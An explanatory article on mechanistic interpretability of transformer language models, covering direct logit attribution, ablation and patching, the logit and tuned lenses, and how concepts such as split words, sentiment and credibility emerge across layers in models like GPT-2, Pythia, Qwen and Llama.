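# How concepts emerge across the layers of a transformer language model, and what the late MLPs add to its output

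## How a transformer layer adds to the prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every candidate for what comes next. The text passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, has 96. Each layer adds to a running vector rather than replacing what the earlier layers produced, and the final state of that vector determines the prediction.

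Because each layer only adds to a running sum, researchers can examine the sum partway through the model to find out at what depth a concept becomes readable and what the last layers still contribute. A concept here is any property of the text or of the coming output, such as the country a sentence is about or the language of the next word. The first evidence came from GPT-2 and models of its generation, and researchers have since studied newer open models such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3.

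### The running vector

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 100,000 entries. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then keeps one vector at each token position, called the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the original embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point, and most later work builds on this account.

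Each layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network or FFN). Each component uses the stream to compute a vector, called its write, which it then adds to the stream.

Attention moves information between positions through heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, which determine where it reads, and passes what it reads through further matrices, which determine what it writes. These two steps are separable, so a head's attention weights alone don't determine what it contributes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a document that mentions the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing that favours "Yuki", while another puts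 only 0.08 there and writes output that strongly favours the name.

The MLP applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from elsewhere in the text. In a standard transformer, the MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters. In the usual arrangement, set out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the MLP reads the residual stream after the same layer's attention has written to it, so it can use information that attention has just added.

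For one token position, the whole layer comes down to

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where h_l is the residual stream after layer l, a_l is the attention write and m_l is the MLP write. Nothing in this equation erases anything. A write stays in the sum for good, and a later layer can remove it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

### From the vector to probabilities

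After the last layer, L, the model turns the stream at the current position into a prediction:

p = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_L))

Norm normalises the vector, bringing it to a standard size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Many newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3, use RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries instead. In both cases, the divisor depends on the vector itself. Similar normalisation steps come before each attention part and each MLP.

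W_U is the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying by it gives each token a score, its logit. Softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit changes none of the probabilities, and the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 Small. After "A report about the Impressionists", the logit of "has" is 3.1 higher than that of "have". Since e to the power 3.1 is about 22, "has" should be about 22 times as probable, and the model does give them probabilities of 2.2 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

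### One direct effect per component

Written out over all the layers, the update equation becomes one long sum:

h_L = h_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_L + m_L

Here h_0 is the embedding. The unembedding is linear, so multiplying the sum by it is the same as multiplying each term by it and adding up the results. Normalisation is the one obstacle, because its divisor σ depends on all the terms together. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, get around it by fixing σ at the value it took when the model ran. For a token t, the logit then splits into

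z_t = (u_t·h_0 + u_t·a_1 + u_t·m_1 + … + u_t·a_L + u_t·m_L) / σ

where u_t is the token's row of the unembedding with the learned weights of the normalisation multiplied in. (LayerNorm's subtraction is linear too and causes no trouble. Its bias adds a constant for each token.) Each term is the direct effect of one component: the amount by which its write raises or lowers the logit with no later layer in between. GPT-3 would have 193 such terms, two for each layer and one for the embedding. The split assumes a model that normalises before each component reads, as GPT-2 does. Models like the original BERT, which normalise after each addition, need a different decomposition, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out.

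This made-up example uses a three-token vocabulary and leaves out normalisation. The text is "The capital of France is", and a late MLP is about to add its output to the residual stream.

| Token | Logit before | MLP adds | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.0 | +2.0 | 4.0 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Rome | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| the | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

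Before the MLP's write, the model's best guess is "the", perhaps on the way to a phrase like "the city of Paris". Afterwards it is "Paris", by a wide margin. Adding 2.0 to the logit of "Paris" would alone have raised the probability of "Paris" to 0.77, and subtracting 1.0 from the logit of "the" would alone have raised it to 0.45. "Rome" loses more than half its probability even though its logit doesn't change. A direct effect on a single logit therefore means little without knowing how the competing logits changed, which is why many studies report the difference between two tokens' logits, or subtract the average over the vocabulary first.

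With σ frozen, the terms add up exactly to the logits that the model produced. But a write's term can differ from the amount the logit would change without that write, because removing it also changes the size of the vector and so rescales everything that remains. Suppose a write contributes 1 to a logit of 11, and σ would be 5 per cent smaller without it. The other contributions, worth 10, would grow to about 10.5, so the logit would fall by roughly 0.5, half the write's term.

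Errors of that size occur in practice. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the frozen-scale estimate with the exact direct effect for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages. The estimate was off by 49 per cent of the average effect's size. When they fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant in place of σ, the error disappeared, as it must when the scale is fixed. The 49 per cent figure is for the correct token's logit alone. The error should be smaller when comparing two tokens, because the rescaling then acts only on the gap between their logits. In the example above, if a rival token has a logit of 9 and the write contributes nothing directly to it, removing the write shrinks the gap by about 0.95, close to the 1 that the split gives.

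A larger limitation of the split is that it leaves out indirect effects, so it is least reliable for early components and most reliable for late ones. A write goes straight to the unembedding, but it also changes the input of every later attention head and MLP, and the direct effect doesn't include those changes. In "The capital of France is", the model reads its prediction from the stream at "is". An MLP write at the position of "France" has zero direct effect on that prediction, but the answer may still depend on it entirely, because attention can carry it to "is". No layer follows the last MLP, so Elhage and colleagues describe the effect of its neurons on the logits as a simple linear function (normalisation aside).

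In a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect on the top token with its total effect on factual prompts. The total effect is the change in that token's logit when they replaced the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement could also have disrupted later layers. This happened because later layers changed their own outputs and made up part of the loss. Outside the late layers, the two measures hardly correlated. In one example, after the researchers knocked out attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before.

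### Ablation, patching and probing

To measure a component's total effect on the output, researchers have to intervene in the network. The crudest method is ablation, in which they replace what the component adds to the residual stream with zero, an average or a value from another prompt, and see how the output changes. Ablation can show that the output depends on the component, but not what the component computes. A small change also doesn't prove that the component normally does nothing, because other layers may compensate for the ablation.

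The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites several studies in which the choice of ablation changed which components looked important. Replacing an output with zero may put the stream in a state that never occurs with ordinary text, while using an average is usually milder. Good controls help as much, because they can show whether an ablation simply broke the model. Gema and colleagues disabled 50 heads of Qwen3-8B, selected by their direct-effect score, by giving each head an average query (the vector that steers where it reads). The model's score on a long-document retrieval test fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling random heads instead left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, and the model could still recall memorised facts and do simple arithmetic without the selected heads.

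Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on "The capital of Germany is", replace the activation at one layer with the one from "The capital of France is", and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Berlin". If it does, the activation carries information that can shift the answer through the later layers. Patching does not show whether this is the only route or how the activation encodes the information, and the result is specific to the difference between the two prompts.

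Patching and the direct effect can identify quite different components. Gema and colleagues ranked attention heads by both methods, and the two top-ten lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Most of the top heads in both rankings were in the upper layers, though, so in these models the direct effect was fairly good at predicting the depth of the heads that patching ranked highest, but poor at predicting which heads they were.

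Probing examines a model without changing its computation. The researcher trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a property of the text from the residual stream at some layer. If the classifier succeeds on new text, the stream at that layer contains enough information to recover the property by simple means, though later layers may not use that information. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

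### Decodable, used, or already in the output

A sentence like "the model has the answer by layer 15" can mean three things. The first is that a probe can decode the concept from the stream at that layer. The second is that the model uses the concept there, so changing it at that layer changes the output. The third is that the concept already changes the predicted token, meaning the token that ranks highest if one applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at that layer.

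The residual stream can contain a concept that later layers depend on before that concept changes the logit of the answer. On "The capital of France is", a probe might find "France" in the stream at some middle layer, and patching in "Germany" there might change the answer to "Berlin", even though applying the unembedding at that layer still ranks "the" first and the logit of "Paris" has not yet moved.

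The next token can sometimes be decoded from the stream many layers before plain unembedding reveals it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a lens for each layer, which maps the stream towards its final form before unembedding. In 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, the lens recovered the model's eventual top token from layer 1 at about 20 per cent of positions. Plain unembedding recovered almost nothing until the last phase of the network. Some of that 20 per cent may reflect tokens that nearly always follow others ("Obama" after "Barack"), because a trained map can learn such pairs from the current token's embedding alone. The result shows that the output can sometimes be predicted from layer 1, but it doesn't show that the model has already computed it there.

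The opposite mismatch may also occur. In Gemma-3-12B, the direct-effect score of Gema and colleagues flagged several heads in the first layer whose outputs point towards the answer token, but patching them one at a time did not single them out. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or parallel heads may compensate when only one head is changed, but the researchers could not tell which.

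## Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

A lens turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can compare these probabilities with the model's final prediction to find the layer at which the two begin to agree. The two best-known lenses are the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to the stream, and the tuned lens, which first passes the stream through a map trained for that layer. In the early layers of the same models, the logit lens mostly yields rare, seemingly random tokens, while the tuned lens mostly yields words like "the".

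### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. It takes the stream after layer l and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to it:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

The logit lens uses the formula for the real prediction, with h_l in place of h_L. Since h_L equals h_l plus every later write, the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if all the later writes were zero. In the made-up example about the capital of France, the probabilities before the MLP's write are a logit lens prediction.

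The post reads predictions from the layers of the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48, as it processes part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave tokens with the right part of speech or style, and still later ones gave better guesses, although some of these stages were sometimes missing. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer predicted "oreceptor" before later layers predicted the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token was "million" and then, in later layers, a comma, while the abstract continues with "billion". By the middle layers, the token that the model finally predicted usually ranked near the top already.

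Some easily predicted words appear in the logit lens only at late layers. In one test, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice, and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked first only in the very last layers. The earlier position evidently held enough information about the word for attention to copy it, but the logit lens showed the word at the predicting position only after attention had copied it there.

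A lens like this is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but have each layer first rotate the stream arbitrarily. The rotation would lose no information, but the logit lens would produce gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 stays readable. Each layer adds to the stream, so keeping the existing coordinates is easier than changing them, and training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. These are only tendencies, so a direction at layer 5 can still mean something different at layer 45.

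### Why the logit lens fails in early layers

The lens works much less well in several other model families. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the top token was often the current token rather than a plausible next token.

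One cause is that the later layers' additions to the residual stream don't average to zero. For example, if they lower the logit of "the" by about 3 on every text, the logit lens leaves out this correction and makes "the" look about 20 times too probable relative to other tokens.

A few dimensions of the stream also vary far more than the rest, but only at some depths. In Pythia 12B, an EleutherAI research model, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the stream's statistics. Because of the final normalisation, a few huge entries change the scale of all the others.

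Even after Belrose and colleagues removed these outliers, the covariance of the stream (which entries tend to vary together) drifted steadily with depth. It often changed sharply at the last layer, the only layer whose output the unembedding was trained to decode.

To measure the resulting error, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

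KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. In the capital-of-France example, the distribution before the MLP's write is just under 1 bit away from the one after it. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits. The same comparison between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times as large, gives 0.0068 bits. With a bias of 4 bits, some of the movement from layer to layer is unrelated to the text, since anyone who knows the bias can predict the direction of that movement.

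### The tuned lens

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues proposed is a learned map for each layer, which they apply before the final step:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l stands in for the average of what the later layers would have added, and the matrix A_l maps directions at layer l to the ones the unembedding uses. The unembedding stays fixed. In the largest GPT-2, whose stream has 1,600 dimensions, A_l has about 2.6 million entries, whereas a new unembedding for one layer would have 80 million.

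To train the lens, the researchers run the frozen model on ordinary text and record, at each position, the stream at layer l and the model's final distribution, p_final. They start with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, so that the tuned lens equals the logit lens. Then they adjust both by gradient descent to minimise the average over all positions of

KL(p_final ‖ TunedLens_l(h_l))

Belrose and colleagues trained their lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. It predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer they tested in the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B.

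The lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the token that actually came next. Training on the actual token would reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. The lens can still learn shortcuts for the work of later layers, such as the step from "Barack" to "Obama", so its reading is a forecast of the final output and can include results the model has not yet computed at that layer.

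Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens and the model rely on the same information. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions in the stream that most influenced the lens. They replaced the stream's component along each direction with its average value and let the rest of the model run. Directions that mattered more to the lens generally mattered more to the model too, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model.

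A related test at every layer of Pythia 160M replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from another text, then compared the shift in the lens's prediction with the shift in the model's output. The shifts agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, and better in late layers than in early ones. So the evidence that the tuned lens tracks the model is weakest in the early layers, where researchers most need it.

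Belrose and colleagues also checked the lens against the training history of Pythia 12B. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing and the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. Answers that settled later in training also tended to settle at later layers. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks with the tuned lens, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, but negative on two of them with the logit lens.

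A prediction read from an intermediate layer can be more accurate than the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues found that when the example answers in a prompt were wrong, the tuned lens was more accurate at some layer than the model itself, for most models and tasks. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one.

Trained lenses can also do worse than the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) reports results for tuned lenses trained on image tokens in four models that each combine a language model with an image encoder. The share of tokens with an interpretable reading was 1.8 percentage points higher than with the logit lens in one model and lower in the other three. In one of those three, the tuned lens helped in the early layers but lowered the share by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31, even though its training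 closely followed the original recipe and used its safeguards against this kind of drift.

### Common words as early guesses

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied published tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, recorded the top token at every layer and sorted these tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

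In Pythia-6.9B, one of those ten tokens was the top prediction for more than 75 per cent of the passages at layer 1 and for 33 per cent at the last layer. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common were the top prediction for about 10 per cent of passages in the early layers and for roughly four times as many at the end.

Gupta and colleagues found that later layers overturn about 60 to 80 per cent of early guesses across the four models. By the final layer, Pythia-6.9B had dropped almost 80 per cent of the common-token guesses from layer 1, and nearly all of the guesses from outside the 1,000 most common tokens. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their account, attention has gathered little context by the early layers and the model has not yet used the knowledge stored in its middle MLPs, so its best guess is a word that is common in text generally.

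They also recorded the first layer at which the token the model finally predicted ranked first. For determiners such as "the", that layer was around 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, it was closer to 20.

When a factual answer had several tokens, such as "New York City" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the first token became the top prediction at a later layer than the others. In correct three-token answers from Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict. Single-token answers became the top prediction around layer 15, much earlier than the first token of a longer answer, but Gupta and colleagues did not find this difference among wrong answers.

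### Whether the lens supplies the guess itself

A tuned lens can predict common words without using any information from the stream. If the stream at some layer held no usable information about the next token, training would lead the lens to make no use of it and to rely on b_l, which would give roughly the model's average prediction everywhere. "The" and the comma rank near the top of that average, so every early guess would be a common token, and most would be wrong. Gupta and colleagues found something close to this at layer 1, so their result alone can't show whether the model begins by proposing common words or the lens is falling back on averages.

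A lens can look successful even when its predictions are uninformative. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses average derivatives in place of a trained map. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal test of this lens. One version seemed to do well on GPT-2 by one measure, but only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 test prompts, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces.

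Gupta and colleagues ran two controls to test this objection. They first compared the average probability that the tuned lens gives each token with the average at the model's last layer. In Pythia-6.9B the two matched, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in the early layers. The match shows that the tuned lens doesn't put too much weight on common tokens overall, but it could still be falling back on averages, because a lens that gave the model's average prediction at every position would pass the test perfectly.

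The matching averages also mean that uncertainty alone can explain the 75 per cent figure. If a lens gives "the" a probability of 5 per cent at every position and every other token less, "the" is the top guess every time, although its average probability is only 5 per cent. The surplus of common words among the top guesses at layer 1 therefore need not reflect any preference for those words beyond their normal frequency.

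For the other control, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, which reduced its influence on training to that of a much rarer word. In the early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top guess, so it doesn't rank high merely because it dominates the loss. However, the same A_l and b_l serve the whole vocabulary, and the other common tokens kept their full weight in training, so "the" could still have risen along with them.

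Gupta and colleagues also argue that the early streams differ from the later ones, because common words dominate only in the early layers even though the lens was trained the same way at every layer. But a lens that falls back on averages wherever it can extract little information would produce the same pattern.

The layer-1 reading probably reflects more than averages. About 20 per cent of the common-word guesses in Pythia-6.9B lasted to the final layer, and a lens that always gave the same answer would probably do worse, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5 per cent of the text. The current token could account for much of the difference, because "of" makes "the" likely without any wider context. Together, the controls support the modest claim that a linear map can extract little from the early stream beyond this kind of guess. They don't show that the early layers compute the guess, or that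 later layers start from it.

The early arrival of function words is open to the same doubt. If the lens ranks "the" first at many positions in the early layers, it scores an early match whenever "the" is the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues found a similar order when they used the layer after which the token stays on top, but this measure also counts a lucky guess as early if no other token later replaces it. The later arrival of nouns and verbs is harder to attribute to the lens, because a lens that falls back on averages would hardly ever rank them first.

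### Patching the answer from one task into another

Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment whose outcome doesn't depend on a lens. They used two kinds of prompt, each with four solved examples. One was a question from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions with the answers A, B, C and D. The other was a sentence for the model to label "positive" or "negative". They copied the stream from the position that produces the sentiment label to the answer position of an MMLU question, at the same layer.

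Pythia-6.9B still answered the exam question with a letter when the patch was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was past a certain depth. The patch changed only one position, so after an early patch the remaining attention layers could still retrieve the options from the exam question. After a late patch, the remaining layers no longer changed the type of answer.

The tuned lens predicted the depth of this switch fairly well. Gupta and colleagues looked for the first layer at which the lens's top four tokens were the four letters, or its top two were the sentiment labels. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, that layer matched the depth of the switch in the patching experiment. In Llama 3 8B it came later than the switch, because the lens still ranked close but invalid answers, such as "neutral" or a lowercase letter, among the top tokens.

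This is good evidence that the lens can track the type of answer through the middle of a network. It doesn't test the common-word guesses at layer 1 or show when the model chooses between the options. According to the lens, the options reach the top of its ranking within the first half of the network, and the choice comes later. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing after the four options had reached the top. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

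### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

Lombardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on eight newer models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They studied both the lenses' predictions and the corrections the lenses make. They write the map as I + A_l, where I leaves the stream unchanged, so A_l holds only the change needed before the unembedding can decode the stream. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and their strengths, to find the directions on which A_l acts most strongly, and then measured how much these directions overlap from one layer to the next. The overlap rose, levelled off and then fell, and the two bends in the curve mark the borders between three phases.

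| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 19.8% | 59.0% | 21.2% |
| Trained lens finds the final top token | 20%, rising to 35% | rising to about 56% | above 56% |
| Logit lens finds it | about 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |
| Size of MLP writes relative to attention writes | 2.4–3.2 times in Qwen2.5, closer to equal in OLMo2 | roughly equal | larger in both families |

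The trained lens's starting value is rough (the paper gives about 20 per cent for layer 1 in one place and 28 to 33 per cent in another), but the gap between the two lenses is much larger than that discrepancy. At the end of the second phase, almost 80 per cent of the way through the network, a linear map can recover the final token at more than half of all positions, while the model's own unembedding recovers it at no more than about one in ten. Lombardo and colleagues interpret the phases as introducing a set of candidates, raising one above the others, and finally writing it in a form the unembedding can read.

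The percentages are averages and vary with the model's depth. The last phase had the same number of layers in all the Qwen2.5 models and grew only slightly with depth in OLMo2. Nearly all the extra layers in the deeper Qwen2.5 models were in the middle phase, as were about 60 per cent of those in the deeper OLMo2 models. There were only eight models in all, so each trend is based on only a few data points.

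The absolute size of the layers' updates (attention and MLP writes together) grew with depth and rose steeply in the last phase, by up to 10 times, but their influence on the prediction didn't necessarily grow as much. Lombardo and colleagues found the updates nearly at right angles to the stream at every depth, so each one makes the stream longer, and a later write of the same size has less effect after the final normalisation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), by Csordás, Manning and Potts, measures the writes relative to the stream they join in models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families, and finds that by this measure layers in the second half contribute much less than those in the first half.

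The same caution applies to the MLPs' larger share in the last phase. Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the MLPs there draw on stored knowledge to write the final prediction into the stream. But the ratio compares only the lengths of the writes. A long write barely changes the probabilities if it points in directions that the unembedding maps to small changes in the logits, or if it raises all logits by the same amount.

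Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for what the phases do is correlational, since they didn't intervene in the models. The method may also contribute to the border of the last phase. Near the end of the network the lens has little left to correct, so A_l shrinks and its strongest directions may become less stable, which would reduce the overlap between layers regardless of what the model computes. The growth of the updates is better evidence of a real change, because measuring it requires no lens. The logit lens's late rise doesn't depend on the trained map either, but it must reach full agreement at the last layer by definition, so only the timing of the rise is informative. Activation patching, which they propose as a next step, could test whether the model's computation changes at these borders.

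## How concepts form in the early and middle layers

When a tokenizer splits a word into fragments, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table", the model has to join them before later layers can treat "table" as a single concept. Researchers call this step detokenization, and in the models they have tested it happens within the first third of the layers. More abstract concepts, such as certainty or sentiment, are harder to locate because the depth at which they seem to form depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

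### Joining word fragments

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, so that they had a correct result to compare against. They worked mostly on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They number layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second layer.

One experiment split words into fragments and compared the residual stream at the last fragment with the stream that the whole word produces, both near the end of the network (layer 30). The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top next-token prediction matched the one for the whole word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the lowest fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" hardly changed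 the predictions. When the split was "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations like "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

To separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter paired words that end in the same fragment. The model reassembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reassembles "error" badly from "err" and "or". Any difference at the position of the shared "or" must come from the fragment before it, and only attention can carry that information across. When they patched the layer-1 attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the residual stream at layer 30 moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, the patch closed 53 per cent of the gap to an intact run.

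In other pairs, the first fragment is the same and the last one differs, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, patching the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the layer-1 MLP's output closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the fragment already at the current position.

The attention write moves the representation only slightly toward the whole word. Three heads produce most of its effect, and their writes have an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the whole word's embedding. The effect is also fairly specific to split words. On the same measure, this kind of patch closed 51 per cent of the gap for split words, but about 6 per cent for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

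How the MLP combines the two is less certain. Busigin and Pinter multiplied its output by factors from 0 to 4. The similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 at the normal size, then fell. They take this as evidence against the idea that the MLP looks up a stored entry for the word. But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, and scaling a vector from a lookup table would also have changed the similarity smoothly. The similarity of 0.78 without the MLP's output also shows that other components contribute. Removing the MLP in layer 0 did about as much damage as removing this one, while removing any single MLP after layer 3 made little difference.

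Longer words take only a few more layers. The stream at the last fragment held enough information to close 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for two-fragment words and by layer 6 for six-fragment words. The middle positions pass information on to the last one. When the researchers corrupted the stream at all the middle positions of five-fragment words, the similarity at the last position fell by up to 21 per cent, even though the middle fragments themselves were unchanged.

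Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models from eight families and found the same division of labour in all of them, within the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers. The depth varied with how a model represents position. Models with rotary position embeddings, which let attention use the distance between tokens directly, needed 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10. The researchers suggest that attention can find the preceding token in one step when it can use relative distance, but they have not tested this.

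The researchers could also predict from an early layer whether the model would successfully join the pieces of a split word. For Llama 2 7B, they used the difference between the average streams of successful and failed splits at layer 2 as a probe. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe scored 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers compared only the best and worst fifths of the splits. Their method also can't test rare words and names that have no single token, which are the words a model most often receives in pieces.

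### Dating a concept with probes

Researchers can compare the stream of a split word with that of the whole word, but a concept like certainty has no such reference. They instead compare texts that express the concept with texts that don't, and look for the layer at which the model's activations separate the two. A probe might first beat chance at layer 5 and do best at layer 20, while the direction it relies on keeps changing until layer 28. Any of these layers could count as the one where the concept emerges.

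Two preprints by James Henry, an independent researcher and the sole author of both, show how much the choice matters. He posted them in May 2026 and revised them in August, when he withdrew several of his own claims. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, studied seven concepts in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept he ran 250 pairs of contrasting passages through the model, recorded the stream at the last token, and computed a separation score at every layer:

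S(l) = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √(½ · (tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average streams of the two groups at layer l, and tr Σ is the total variance within a group. The score rises when the averages move apart relative to the spread around them.

The curve often has several peaks. Henry divides the network at the low points between them and finds an average of 2.2 regions per concept in each model. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, credibility has a modest peak at layer 9 and a much larger one at layer 45, so it emerges either 19 or 94 per cent of the way through the network, depending on which peak is used. The main peaks for the other six concepts are at layer 13 for negation, 21 for the order of events in time, 23 for both certainty and moral valence, 24 for sentiment and 25 for causation. These figures also depend on the data. In the May version, before Henry rebuilt his dataset, the main peak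 for credibility was at layer 29.

Henry had predicted that concepts would form in a consistent order across models. He tested this by comparing the order in each of 29 models with the average order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. He first ordered the concepts by the region where each had its highest overall score, which combines the height of a peak with its width and with how concentrated the activations are. The median correlation was 0.05, so there was no consistent order. When he used the region with the tallest peak instead, the median was 0.43. He reports the lower figure as his main result, and he could not reproduce the 0.47 from his first version. None of the seven predictions he had published in advance was confirmed.

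The passages also add uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all of them for the seven-concept study, so the results partly reflect how that model portrays credibility or certainty. In a check on four models, switching to passages from 14 generators moved a concept's peak by a median of about 9 percentage points of depth.

### When the direction stops changing

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), which covers 17 concepts in 29 models, uses the depth at which the direction separating the two groups settles as its criterion. Henry compared the direction at the start of each region with the direction at its end and found an average cosine similarity of 0.285, so the direction rotates substantially while the concept forms. By comparison, two estimates from separate halves of the same texts at the same layer had a similarity of about 0.97. Henry measured this baseline where the signal is strongest,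 so noise at the start of a region may account for some of the apparent rotation, though probably not most of it. A probe trained at one layer could therefore miss a concept a few layers later even if the concept is still there.

Henry treats a concept's direction as settled at the layer just after the concept's highest-scoring region. Across 23 models, the depths for some of the concepts were as follows.

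| Concept | Mean depth | Median depth |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| Sentiment | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Moral valence | 72.8% | 91.7% |
| Credibility | 73.9% | 75.0% |
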